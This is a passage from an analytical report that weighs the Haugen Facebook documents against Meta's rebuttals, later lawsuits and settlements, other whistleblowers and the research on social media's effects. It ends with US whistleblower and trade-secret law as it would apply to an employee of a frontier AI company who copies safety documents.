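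The three figures are compatible. If Facebook ranks hateful posts lower, users see fewer of them and prevalence falls, even if its systems delete no more than before. Rosen disputed the conclusion that Facebook's efforts were failing, but he did not dispute the estimate of 3 to 5 percent or offer a better one. The fall in prevalence is a good reason to doubt that conclusion in its simplest form.

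He was less successful in answering the accusation that Facebook had misrepresented its progress. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but the similar 94 percent figure that Zuckerberg had given Congress had the same weakness. The *Journal* also reported that in 2019 Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and had made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Such changes can raise the proactive rate without the technology improving. If Facebook's systems find 90 of the posts it removes and users' complaints lead it to another 30, the proactive rate is 75 percent. If complaints then lead to only ten removals, the rate rises to 90 percent, although Facebook is removing fewer posts.

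Prevalence has its own weakness, which the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, had pointed out a year earlier. Facebook then put the figure at 10 to 11 views in every 10,000, which the League calculated could mean as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week, Fortune (2020) reported. On the same assumptions, the lower rate in 2021 would still mean about 5 billion. The League also objected that the average ignored algorithms that showed more hate speech to people already looking for it. Facebook replied that nobody should use the measure to draw conclusions about the average user's experience. If so, a low prevalence was not much reassurance to people in places such as Afghanistan, where Facebook caught under 1 percent of hate speech, according to an internal estimate.

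Rosen promised that the accounting firm EY would audit Facebook's published metrics. The audit could show whether Facebook had calculated prevalence correctly, but it would not test the leaked estimate of the share of hate speech Facebook removed, because the company did not publish that figure.

### The 2018 ranking change

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts in the News Feed partly by how likely they were to produce "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares. It said the change would bring friends and families closer. Its researchers later warned of "unhealthy" side effects. According to CBS News, they found that the models meant to encourage contact between friends and relatives were also driving users towards misinformation and divisive content. This happens because anger often prompts people to comment on a post, and a system that counts comments in a post's favour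 is then more likely to show it to others.

*The Washington Post* found in the Haugen documents that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". Facebook reduced the weight of the angry face in stages and had set it to zero by September 2020. The company did act on this warning, but it took three years.

Facebook told CBS News that its ranking changes were not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing long before Facebook existed. The second point is plainly correct, and it works as a reply to critics who blame Facebook for political polarisation as a whole. But the researchers had claimed only that the ranking system favoured divisive posts. Facebook did not deny this, and the growth of partisan divisions before Facebook has no bearing on it.

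### Zuckerberg's note

Zuckerberg answered Haugen's testimony on the evening she gave it, 5 October 2021, in a note to employees that he also posted publicly (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He began with the outage that had taken all of Facebook's services offline the day before. He then wrote that most of the staff would not recognise "the false picture of the company that is being painted" (quoted in McGregor 2021, *Mark Zuckerberg says he’s ‘proud of everything’ Facebook does*), but he did not call any document a forgery.

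Mark Zuckerberg said it was "just not true" that Facebook put profit before safety and well-being. *Mark Zuckerberg hits back at Facebook whistleblower claims* (Milmo, 2021) reports that he called it "deeply illogical" to suggest that the company deliberately pushed content that made people angry in order to profit, arguing that its money came from advertisers, who do not want to appear beside harmful or angry posts. He also defended the 2018 ranking change, writing that Facebook had made it knowing that people would spend less time on the site, which a company interested only in profit would not have done.

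The point about the 2018 change makes it less likely that Facebook adopted the new ranking simply to keep people scrolling. But the more damaging documents, such as the memo on Zuckerberg's April 2020 decision, concern what the company did after its researchers had reported the side effects. Zuckerberg could have released the minutes of the April discussion or explained his reasons. The note instead contains a general argument about the company's incentives, which should count for less than evidence of a particular decision.

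Zuckerberg was also answering a stronger accusation than Haugen had made. In her account, the company rewarded engagement, anger produced engagement, and managers were reluctant to give up any of that engagement. This could happen without anyone wanting users to be angry. She still held that view in an interview with Connor (2026), *Facebook whistleblower: Mark Zuckerberg isn’t evil*, where she said the problem was the "very historically unique conditions" in which he runs the company.

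### The case against Haugen

Facebook's press office focused on Haugen's credentials. In a statement after the hearing, it described her as a former product manager who had worked at the company for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. It added that she had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. During her testimony, a company spokesman had written on Twitter that she had not worked on child safety. Senator Blackburn read his message aloud and invited him to testify under oath.

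| Charge | Was it accurate? | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two years at the company | Yes, narrowly | Her claims about Facebook's habits over many years |
| No direct reports | She did not dispute it | Very little, since junior staff could read the same pages |
| No decision-making meetings with top executives | She did not claim otherwise | Her explanations of their motives |
| No work on child safety | Yes, as she told the senators | Her interpretation of the Instagram research |
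| The documents were "stolen" | She had taken them without permission, but Facebook did not sue | Nothing in the documents |

Most of these facts are relevant to how far to trust Haugen's opinions. She and Horwitz guessed that bonuses explained the April 2020 decision, but neither had attended the discussion, and an executive who had could have given a better account of it. The evidence on cross-check, hate speech and ranking, however, came from employees who had worked on those subjects, and it would have been the same if an intern had photographed it. Calling the papers "stolen" even made them slightly more credible, since it implied that they really were Facebook's.

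Other critics looked at who was helping her. Her American publicist had worked for Barack Obama. Her press and government relations in Europe were handled by Luminate, an organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, the eBay billionaire and a well-known critic of the large technology companies. Omidyar had also given money to Whistleblower Aid. To some commentators, this support made her look like the front of a political campaign for regulation rather than a lone employee acting on her conscience.

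Haugen replied that non-profit groups paid only for travel and similar costs, and her work with Horwitz had begun months before she had any publicity help. The help she received is a good reason to ask why some documents became famous and others did not, and who chose the timing. But the researchers finished their reports before any of these backers were involved, so the backers cannot have influenced the contents.

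### What Facebook could have released

Facebook's most substantial general objection was that Haugen had copied documents selectively. Clegg complained of "cherry-picking" as early as September 2021, according to TheWrap's *‘Just Plain False’*, and Facebook repeated the point throughout the autumn. The company was right that outsiders could not know how many safety proposals it had adopted. If it had accepted 95 out of every 100, a collection mostly about the other five would be genuine but still give a very unfair picture.

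Facebook had the rest of the documents, so it could have answered each disputed claim with evidence.

| Disputed claim | What would have tested it | What the company released |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check let prominent users break the rules | The full 2019 review, and a comparison of penalties for listed and ordinary users | A description of the programme, and answers to most of the Board's questions |
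| Facebook removed little hate speech | The method behind the 3 to 5 percent estimate, and results by country | Worldwide prevalence and the proactive rate |
| The 2018 ranking change rewarded anger | Experiments comparing feeds with and without it | General statements about polarisation and well-being |
| Facebook put growth before safety | A list of safety proposals, with each decision and the reasons for it | Its spending on safety and security, $13 billion, and its staff of more than 40,000 |

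In each row, the company released true information that did not directly test the claim. The spending figure is typical. It makes total indifference to safety implausible, but a company can spend $13 billion on safety and still choose growth whenever the two conflict. Boland, the former executive who read some of the documents for CBS News, made almost the same complaint when he said Facebook had hired the world's best researchers and asked them for solutions, then chosen growth "when the moment of choice mattered most".

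For cross-check, Facebook may have had no comparison of penalties to release. When the Board asked for one, Meta said it had no statistically significant data on the subject and had found no research on it. But Facebook had publicly insisted that the same rules applied to everyone, and without such data it could not know whether it was applying them equally.

The company had some good reasons for holding material back. Its lists contained information about individual users, and disclosing detailed criteria might have helped people manipulate the system. It also said it would withhold from the Board any leaked cross-check documents covered by lawyer-client privilege. These concerns justified redactions and confidential review more than they justified disclosing nothing. The Board took legal advice on the privacy of listed users and told Meta that it could have disclosed considerably more while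 still protecting them.

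## What courts, later insiders and researchers found afterwards

In 2021 Facebook could choose which records to release in reply to Haugen. It lost much of that choice when it was sued, because each side in an American civil case can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. By late 2026, plaintiffs and later insiders had produced a large amount of evidence independent of Haugen. Most of it concerned harm to young users, and much less tested her claims about hate speech or violence abroad.

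### What became of the SEC complaints

The SEC has announced no enforcement case over Haugen's complaints in the five years since her lawyers filed the first of them. In October 2021 it declined to say whether it had opened an investigation, according to Kang's *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?* (2021). Meta reported in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts, that government investigations and requests about "a former employee's allegations and release of internal company documents" began in September 2021, but it did not name the agencies or report any result.

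Haugen's accusations never fit neatly into securities law. According to Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021), the SEC would have had to prove that Facebook's statements were misleading and material, and that the company knew they were false. Lawyers quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach* thought that some of the issues might be material but that not all of them were traditional securities fraud claims. A former SEC enforcement lawyer told Axios that about 80 percent of the agency's cases end in a settlement, but no settlement over Haugen's accusations has appeared.

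The SEC's silence is weak evidence about the documents. The agency may have found no violation, doubted that it could prove intent, or put its staff on other work. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek civil penalties, so the deadline for penalising what Facebook said in 2021 has probably passed, unless Meta agreed to extend it. The SEC's whistleblower programme could reward Haugen only if the agency obtained a penalty, so she has probably received nothing from it.

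### The investors' lawsuit

Shareholders sued Facebook in the autumn of 2021. Two pension funds, one from Ohio and one from Denmark, lead the case on behalf of people who bought the company's shares between 27 April and 21 October that year. Their complaint "largely drew on information" from Haugen, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*.

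The investors challenged 60 statements by the company and its executives. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the investors' allegations are true and asks whether they are detailed enough to meet the unusually strict standard for securities fraud, so the order does not settle the facts.

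| Subject of the statements | Challenged | Allowed to proceed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check | 16 | 2 | The Oversight Board had separately found that Facebook understated the programme's reach |
| Ranking and content moderation | 23 | 0 | The investors gave too little detail about the internal reports, which did not clearly contradict the statements |
| Instagram and young users | 17 | 12 | The investors cited extensive internal research |
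| Duplicate accounts | 4 | 0 | The investors relied on a sample of about 5,000 new accounts and did not show that it applied more widely |

Many of the claims failed because the investors took their quotations from the *Journal*'s articles and did not say who had written each document, who had received it or what data it contained. The judge held that she needed such details to treat a document as reliable. The claim based on an estimate that Facebook acted on 3 to 5 percent of hate speech failed partly because the investors did not say whether the estimate covered the whole site or a single region. The judge added that the estimate would not have contradicted Facebook's statement that hate speech was becoming less prevalent.

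The way the documents reached the public contributed to this problem. The amended complaint dates from October 2022, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' law firm, BLB&G. Harvard opened its archive a year later, so most of the Haugen documents were then available only as extracts in news stories. The Instagram slides were an exception because the *Journal* had published six decks, which may help explain why the Instagram claims did better.

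The two surviving claims concern statements that the cross-check programme applied only in limited circumstances. The leaked reports were not enough by themselves, but the judge allowed the claims because the investors could also cite the Oversight Board's transparency report of October 2021, in which the Board criticised Facebook's phrase "small number of decisions".

The investors also had to show that executives knew their statements were misleading. They pointed out that all employees could read the Instagram research, but the judge held that this did not prove any particular executive had read it. She instead inferred that Zuckerberg, head of safety Antigone Davis and Instagram's head of public policy, Karina Newton, knew about the company's research because each had discussed it in public. Mosseri had referred to outside research, and she dismissed the fraud claim against him personally.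 His remark that the effects on teenagers were "quite small" remains in the case against the other defendants.

According to the complaint, Facebook's shares fell by $16.78 after Haugen identified herself on Sunday 3 October 2021. The drop is a poor measure of her effect, because Facebook's worldwide outage happened on the next trading day.

The case continues. In December 2025 the investors asked the court to let them represent all affected shareholders, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025). In February 2026 they filed a new complaint that revived the dismissed claims about Facebook's algorithms and added others about encryption and age checks. In March, Meta asked the court to dismiss the new complaint. The 2024 ruling therefore did not establish that Meta misled anyone, and the judge's rejection of a vaguely described document did not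 mean the document was wrong.

### The cases over harm to young users

Haugen's disclosures had more effect through the states. Eight attorneys general led an investigation of Instagram after the *Journal*'s articles (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Haugen's lawyers had given documents to five of the eight.

Families, school districts and others began suing Meta in January 2022. In 2023 dozens of states also sued, most of them together in federal court. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children, collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, and lied about the risks. The first results came in 2026.

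| Date in 2026 | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico's suit, decided by a jury | A civil penalty of $375 million |
| 25 March | The first of the users' suits in Los Angeles, decided by a jury | $6 million in damages, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube |
| Early August | The second phase in New Mexico, decided by a judge | A further $567 million, a monthly time limit for users under 18, and mandatory warnings |
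| 26 August | The multistate suit in Oakland, California | A settlement of about $17 billion |

Meta said it disagreed with the New Mexico verdict and would appeal the one in Los Angeles. The settlement also ended a separate trial in Tennessee. New Mexico did not take part because it had already won its case, and Florida refused because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

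The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the settlement at up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion. The difference may be due to Texas, which is on Meta's list of participants but not on California's. By Meta's calculation, about $5.3 billion is payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums. That leaves a firm commitment of about $12.7 billion over ten years, compared with company revenue of $201 billion in 2025 alone.

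Some of the terms concern matters in the Haugen documents. Meta must hide like counts from users under 18, although its own trial of that change, Project Daisy, had found no overall improvement in well-being. It must also avoid misleading statements about its safety features and accept an independent auditor. Another term, more promising for science, provides for a new research foundation, to which Meta will supply data from users who consent. Independent scientists had asked for such access in 2021.

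The settlement ended the Oakland trial in its second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so the jury never decided whether the states were right. A judge approved the deal the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", while Meta presented the agreement as extending its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of losing, and Meta had calculated in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts considered that sum unlikely or even impossible.

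### Leaked papers and records obtained by court order

The Haugen documents helped start these cases, but the plaintiffs' later filings relied heavily on records that Meta had to hand over. Massachusetts' complaint, for example, which became public in largely unredacted form in November 2023, describes an exchange in which senior employees wanted to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Zuckerberg rejected the ban in 2020, saying that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they did harm. The 2026 settlement bans such filters for users under 18.

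Haugen had only colleagues' accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted in his other disputed decision of 2020, on the ranking of posts, and had to guess at his reasons. In the filters case, the state had his own explanation, with a date and a list of recipients. The judge in the investors' suit had found these details missing.

Discovery also revealed an experiment that was missing from coverage of the Haugen documents. In November 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on a court filing by school districts and other plaintiffs that described Project Mercury, a study Facebook began in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the plaintiffs, the company then ended the project and attributed the results to negative media coverage, although some of its researchers thought the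 results showed cause and effect. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

Project Mercury is stronger evidence about causes than the Instagram surveys, because researchers compared people who had stopped using the product with people who had not. But participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, which is a real weakness and would fit Meta's explanation. The study also examined Facebook rather than Instagram. It does more damage to the company's claims of openness, because in 2021 Facebook criticised its own surveys for being unable to show causation but did not mention that it had tried an experiment.

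Some of New Mexico's evidence came from its own investigators, who set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and messages the accounts received. Nobody outside the jury can say how much this evidence influenced the verdict compared with Meta's internal documents.

Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the most damaging pages from discovery, much as Haugen and Horwitz did from Workplace. But in court, Meta could respond with the rest of the documents, and both sides could cross-examine the people who wrote them.

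### What the juries decided and what science has shown

A civil jury decides whether the plaintiff's claim under a particular law is more likely than not to be true. New Mexico accused Meta of misleading consumers and endangering children. A state can prove that a company hid what it knew about a danger without proving how much depression Instagram causes among teenagers. The Los Angeles jury considered one user's claim, so its verdict is not a basis for estimating how many other people the product has harmed.

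Scientists usually measure average effects across large groups, and the effects they find are small. They express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. It compared American adults who were paid to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for only the first week. Those who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better.

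An improvement of 0.041 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which is consistent with the concern about teenage girls. But the study included no one under 18, and the weeks before a bitter election were an unusual time to leave social media.

*Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks from social media with longer ones. They argued that people may suffer something like withdrawal during the short breaks, while the longer ones tended to show a benefit. A report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and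 Medicine, released in December 2023, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population.

None of this rules out serious harm to a minority. If leaving Instagram improved the mood of one user in ten by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.04, almost exactly what the large experiment found. The average would be the same if nearly everyone benefited very slightly. To tell these cases apart, researchers need long trials with many teenagers, and they have still run very few such trials. The scientific evidence is therefore compatible with the Los Angeles verdict, but it does not support the claim that Instagram explains the general decline in teenagers' mental health.

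### Arturo Béjar

Arturo Béjar was a director of engineering at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant on Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the company's leaders had ignored his warnings about what happened to teenagers on its platforms. One of those warnings was an email he sent to Zuckerberg on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, about the gap between the company's public figures and what users experienced. He said Zuckerberg never replied.

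Béjar's main evidence was a 2021 survey of more than 230,000 Instagram users, conducted by the app's staff. About one in eight of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous seven days. Béjar argued that prevalence, Facebook's usual public measure, misses much of this experience because a message can distress a 14-year-old without breaking any rule.

The survey is in one respect better evidence than the Instagram research that Haugen copied, because a girl can report that a stranger sent her a sexual message without judging what Instagram did to her mental health. Unlike Haugen, Béjar had also worked on the subject himself, and his work did not depend on her documents.

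Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that prevalence and surveys measure different things and that the company acts on both. Meta also pointed to tools it had introduced for teenagers, including warnings about potentially hurtful comments. The first part of the reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Meta had regularly published the prevalence figures and not the survey. Béjar testified again at the Oakland trial in August 2026, where he said that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety in designing its products.

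### Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on Facebook's relations with governments from 2011 to 2017, before Haugen arrived. In 2024 she filed a complaint with the SEC, and in March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. Her most serious allegation was that Facebook had been willing to build censorship tools for the Chinese government to enter the country, and had misled investors and Congress about its plans. Internal documents supported the complaint, according to *The Washington Post*, while much of the memoir depends on her memory of conversations.

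She also told senators in April 2025 that Facebook had let advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless. A 2017 report in an Australian newspaper gives this some independent support. It covered a leaked document in which Facebook's staff described how they could tell when young users felt insecure or worthless. The company said at the time that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

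Meta called Wynn-Williams's claims false and out of date. It said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that its past interest in China was no secret. It also went to an arbitrator, who in March 2025 temporarily barred her from promoting the book because her severance agreement forbade her to disparage the company. The arbitrator did not rule on whether the book was true. Her evidence adds little to the Haugen documents because it concerns different years and mostly different subjects, but it suggests that complaints about how the company weighed growth against safety began well before 2019.

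### The researchers who testified in September 2025

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025 that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. They were part of a group of current and former employees who had given Congress thousands of pages of documents. Whistleblower Aid, which had represented Haugen, also represented them.

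Sattizahn said that in an interview in Germany, a teenage boy told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said his managers ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record. According to *The Washington Post*, the report Meta's staff eventually produced dealt with the subject only in general terms. Savage testified that Meta had discouraged her from studying harm to children because the company did not want to know that children were using the product.

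Meta said the group had stitched a few examples together to fit a false story. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. It also pointed out that privacy law can require a company to delete information it collected about a child under 13 without a parent's consent.

The 180 studies make it implausible that Meta banned such research altogether, but lawyers could still have narrowed the questions or softened the results in any of them, as alleged. The privacy rule may explain why the team had to delete a recording, but a researcher could have kept an anonymous note of what the boy said. Without the original record, outsiders have to rely on the memories of the people who were in the room.

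### How Meta changed access to its research

The changes began in October 2021, while Haugen was still in the news, when Facebook told employees that it would make some internal discussion groups about safety and elections private, so that only people working on those subjects could join. Later that month it told staff to preserve internal documents and messages going back to 2016 because of the legal inquiries, though this did not require them to create new records.

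Documents from the 2025 group suggest that lawyers also became more involved in the research. *The Washington Post* reported that about six weeks after the Haugen disclosures, Meta changed its rules for studies of sensitive subjects such as children, harassment and politics. Staff were told they could reduce the risk either by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might cover their communications, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

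In October 2025, a District of Columbia Superior Court judge ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages about research on teenagers. She found grounds to believe that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings in order to reduce the company's liability. Meta answered that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research findings.

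There is therefore fairly good evidence that Meta's staff now write less down in research on children and other sensitive subjects. No outsider has measured whether the same is true across the company. Employees still write a great deal, since the 2025 group disclosed thousands of pages, some of which record the pressure to write less.

Such caution would make future leaks less useful even if they were just as large. In 2019 a researcher could tell colleagues that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. A later researcher who follows legal advice might write that some users report mixed experiences, and a photograph of that page would persuade nobody. The caution would also hurt the company, because managers cannot fix a problem that nobody has clearly described to them. Facebook said employees should be able to speak frankly, and the leak gave it a reason to act on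 that concern. But restricting who may study a subject and what they may conclude goes much further than keeping the results private.

### Haugen's view in 2026

Haugen does not think the disclosures have made things better overall. In June, after the two jury verdicts but before the states' settlement, she told Pascual (2026) in *El País*, "We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents." In October she told Nolan (2026), in *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'*, that she had still seen no "culture change" at Meta. The company did not reply to Nolan's request for comment.

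Good evidence supports her view on misinformation, the subject she joined Facebook to work on. In January 2025 Meta announced content policy changes that it said would promote free expression and reduce mistaken enforcement, and it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Haugen had complained in 2021 that the programme reached too few countries.

Cadwalladr's view is harder to defend on the safety of teenagers, at least in the United States. In 2024 Meta introduced separate accounts for them with more protective default settings, and it now has to accept time limits and an outside auditor. Child safety experts and some former employees regard the earlier features as little more than cosmetic, and the auditor will check whether Meta complies with the agreement, not whether the new limits make teenagers safer. Still, six weeks before Cadwalladr wrote in October 2026 that there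 had been "no justice and no accountability", Meta had agreed to pay the states at least $12.7 billion.

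## The law on copying documents from an AI company

Facebook called the Haugen documents "stolen" but never sued her, so no court has decided whether she was entitled to copy them. Suppose an employee of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, followed her example. She works in California, photographs thousands of pages about safety tests, talks to a reporter for months, and then files the pages with the SEC and Congress. Her employer could fire her or sue her for breach of contract or for taking trade secrets, and prosecutors could charge her with a crime. Different laws govern each of these, so a law that protects her from being fired may not protect her from a lawsuit.

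No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so an AI company's employee would have to rely on federal rules about investors and trade secrets, and on her state's law.

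### Confidentiality agreements

American courts usually let adults sign away their rights, but they sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. An employee can't easily predict when they will refuse, so, as LawAI points out, the agreement can deter her even if the company would lose in court.

AI staff often have a lot to lose because they receive much of their pay in shares. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned. After the press reported the terms, the company apologised and promised not to enforce them. Telling the truth does not always protect an employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement was enough to bar her from promoting her Facebook memoir, whether or not it was accurate.

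The main federal limit on confidentiality agreements is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Under the rule, no one may impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The rule does not mention stock market listings. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, observed that it "seemingly could apply to anyone". In 2023 the SEC used it against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy business, which paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* examines a series of settlements over similar clauses since 2015.

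An AI developer therefore cannot use a contract to stop its staff from communicating with the SEC. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It does not mention copying files, and it does not protect an employee if the company sues her over what she told a newspaper.

### Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley

Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley both forbid retaliation, but they cover different employers and different reports.

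Dodd-Frank covers the wider range of employers. Its text, in *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020), bars any "employer", listed or not, from punishing a whistleblower for giving information to the SEC. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee counts as a whistleblower only if they reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Paul Somers had complained only to senior managers, so he could not use the law when his employer fired him. An employee of an AI company who spends months working with a reporter before reporting to the SEC, as Haugen did, would have no Dodd-Frank protection until then.

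Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who report breaches of SEC rules or certain kinds of fraud to a supervisor, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. According to the Labor Department's copy of the law, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, it covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. These include Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but generally not privately held AI developers.

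Neither law protects a leak to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors gave a Seattle newspaper information about the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because a newspaper is not on the law's list of recipients. Federal courts in California must follow that decision.

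### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public on 26 October 2026, *Fortune* reported. Some parts of Sarbanes-Oxley apply as soon as a company files a registration statement, but the whistleblower section applies only once the company's securities are registered for trading or the statement takes effect and the company has to file regular reports. An Anthropic employee who finds a problem between the filing and that date has to rely on Dodd-Frank, so she should go to the SEC before she tells anyone else.

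A listing also gives an insider more statements to compare with internal documents. Haugen's lawyers based their complaints on such comparisons, but the investors who later sued Meta struggled to show that executives knew their statements were misleading. Investors have less to prove when the misstatement is in a prospectus, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 generally makes a company liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if nobody meant to deceive. A dated internal test result that contradicts the prospectus could therefore be enough to establish liability, without evidence of what the chief executive had read.

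The statement must still matter to investors, and a catastrophe may matter much less to them than to the public. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Take a company worth $500 billion, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that would wipe it out:

**expected loss to shareholders = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion**

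A reasonable investor would want to know about that. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their loss would be the same whether the accident cost the rest of the world $1 trillion or $10 trillion. And an accident that killed people without much affecting the share price might not be material. Haugen's lawyers faced the same difficulty when they had to present ethnic violence abroad as a matter of investor protection.

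### The trade secret immunity

Internal safety tests, training methods and the model itself can all be trade secrets, and an employee who wrongfully discloses them may face a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has provided an exception for some whistleblowers. Under section 1833(b) of *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, govinfo's official text of the federal criminal code, a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A whistleblower may also use the secret in a court filing made under seal.

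Each condition would cause trouble for someone who followed Haugen's example. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist, a safety research group or a foreign regulator. A closed briefing for a Senate investigator might satisfy "in confidence", but a televised hearing would not. An employee who gives the same pages to the SEC and a newspaper has immunity for at most the SEC disclosure, and the company would argue that even this disclosure fails the "solely" condition.

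The immunity is also limited to trade secret law, so it doesn't block a claim for breach of contract. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that the immunity doesn't excuse accessing material by unauthorised means. Employers have to mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees against that employee.

An employee may have to prove her purpose before she gets the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued a manager who had carried out boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court could not yet tell what the documents contained or whether he meant to use them for anything else.

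### How courts judge the copying

Whistleblower laws rarely deal with how an employee obtained her evidence. Dodd-Frank protects a "lawful act" of providing information, which leaves open whether taking the documents was lawful. Courts have mostly decided this by asking whether the employee behaved reasonably.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an employment discrimination case, a federal appeals court set out an influential list of factors: how the employee got the documents, who received them, what was in them, why she handed them over, the employer's privacy policy, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. Niswander lost, largely because the papers she gave her lawyers had little to do with her claim. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court used a similar test and ruled for a human resources executive who had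 copied more than 1,800 pages for a sex discrimination suit.

For staff in California, the more worrying precedent is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso suspected her employer of defrauding the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes, or tens of thousands of pages, shortly before she lost her job. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers but would not apply it to copying on that scale. It wanted her to explain why she had reasonably needed the documents for her case, and she had taken too many to justify them all. The company won its claim for breach of contract.

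Haugen copied on a similar scale and took documents far outside her own job, so a judge following *Cafasso* might well have ruled against her on a contract claim. She had some good defenses, since much of the staff could open the same pages and her lawyers redacted names before giving copies to Congress. But the breadth of the documents, which made them convincing to the public, would have made the copying harder to defend in court.

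Courts are more likely to excuse narrower copying. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge in San Diego let a bank's internal auditor argue that public policy excused him for taking documents that supported his reports to regulators. An employee of an AI company would be safest copying a small set of pages, each tied to a specific suspected violation, and listing where investigators can find the rest. That would satisfy the SEC, which can demand the other records, but it would do much less to persuade readers who suspect the employee of choosing the worst pages.

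### Dangers that break no law

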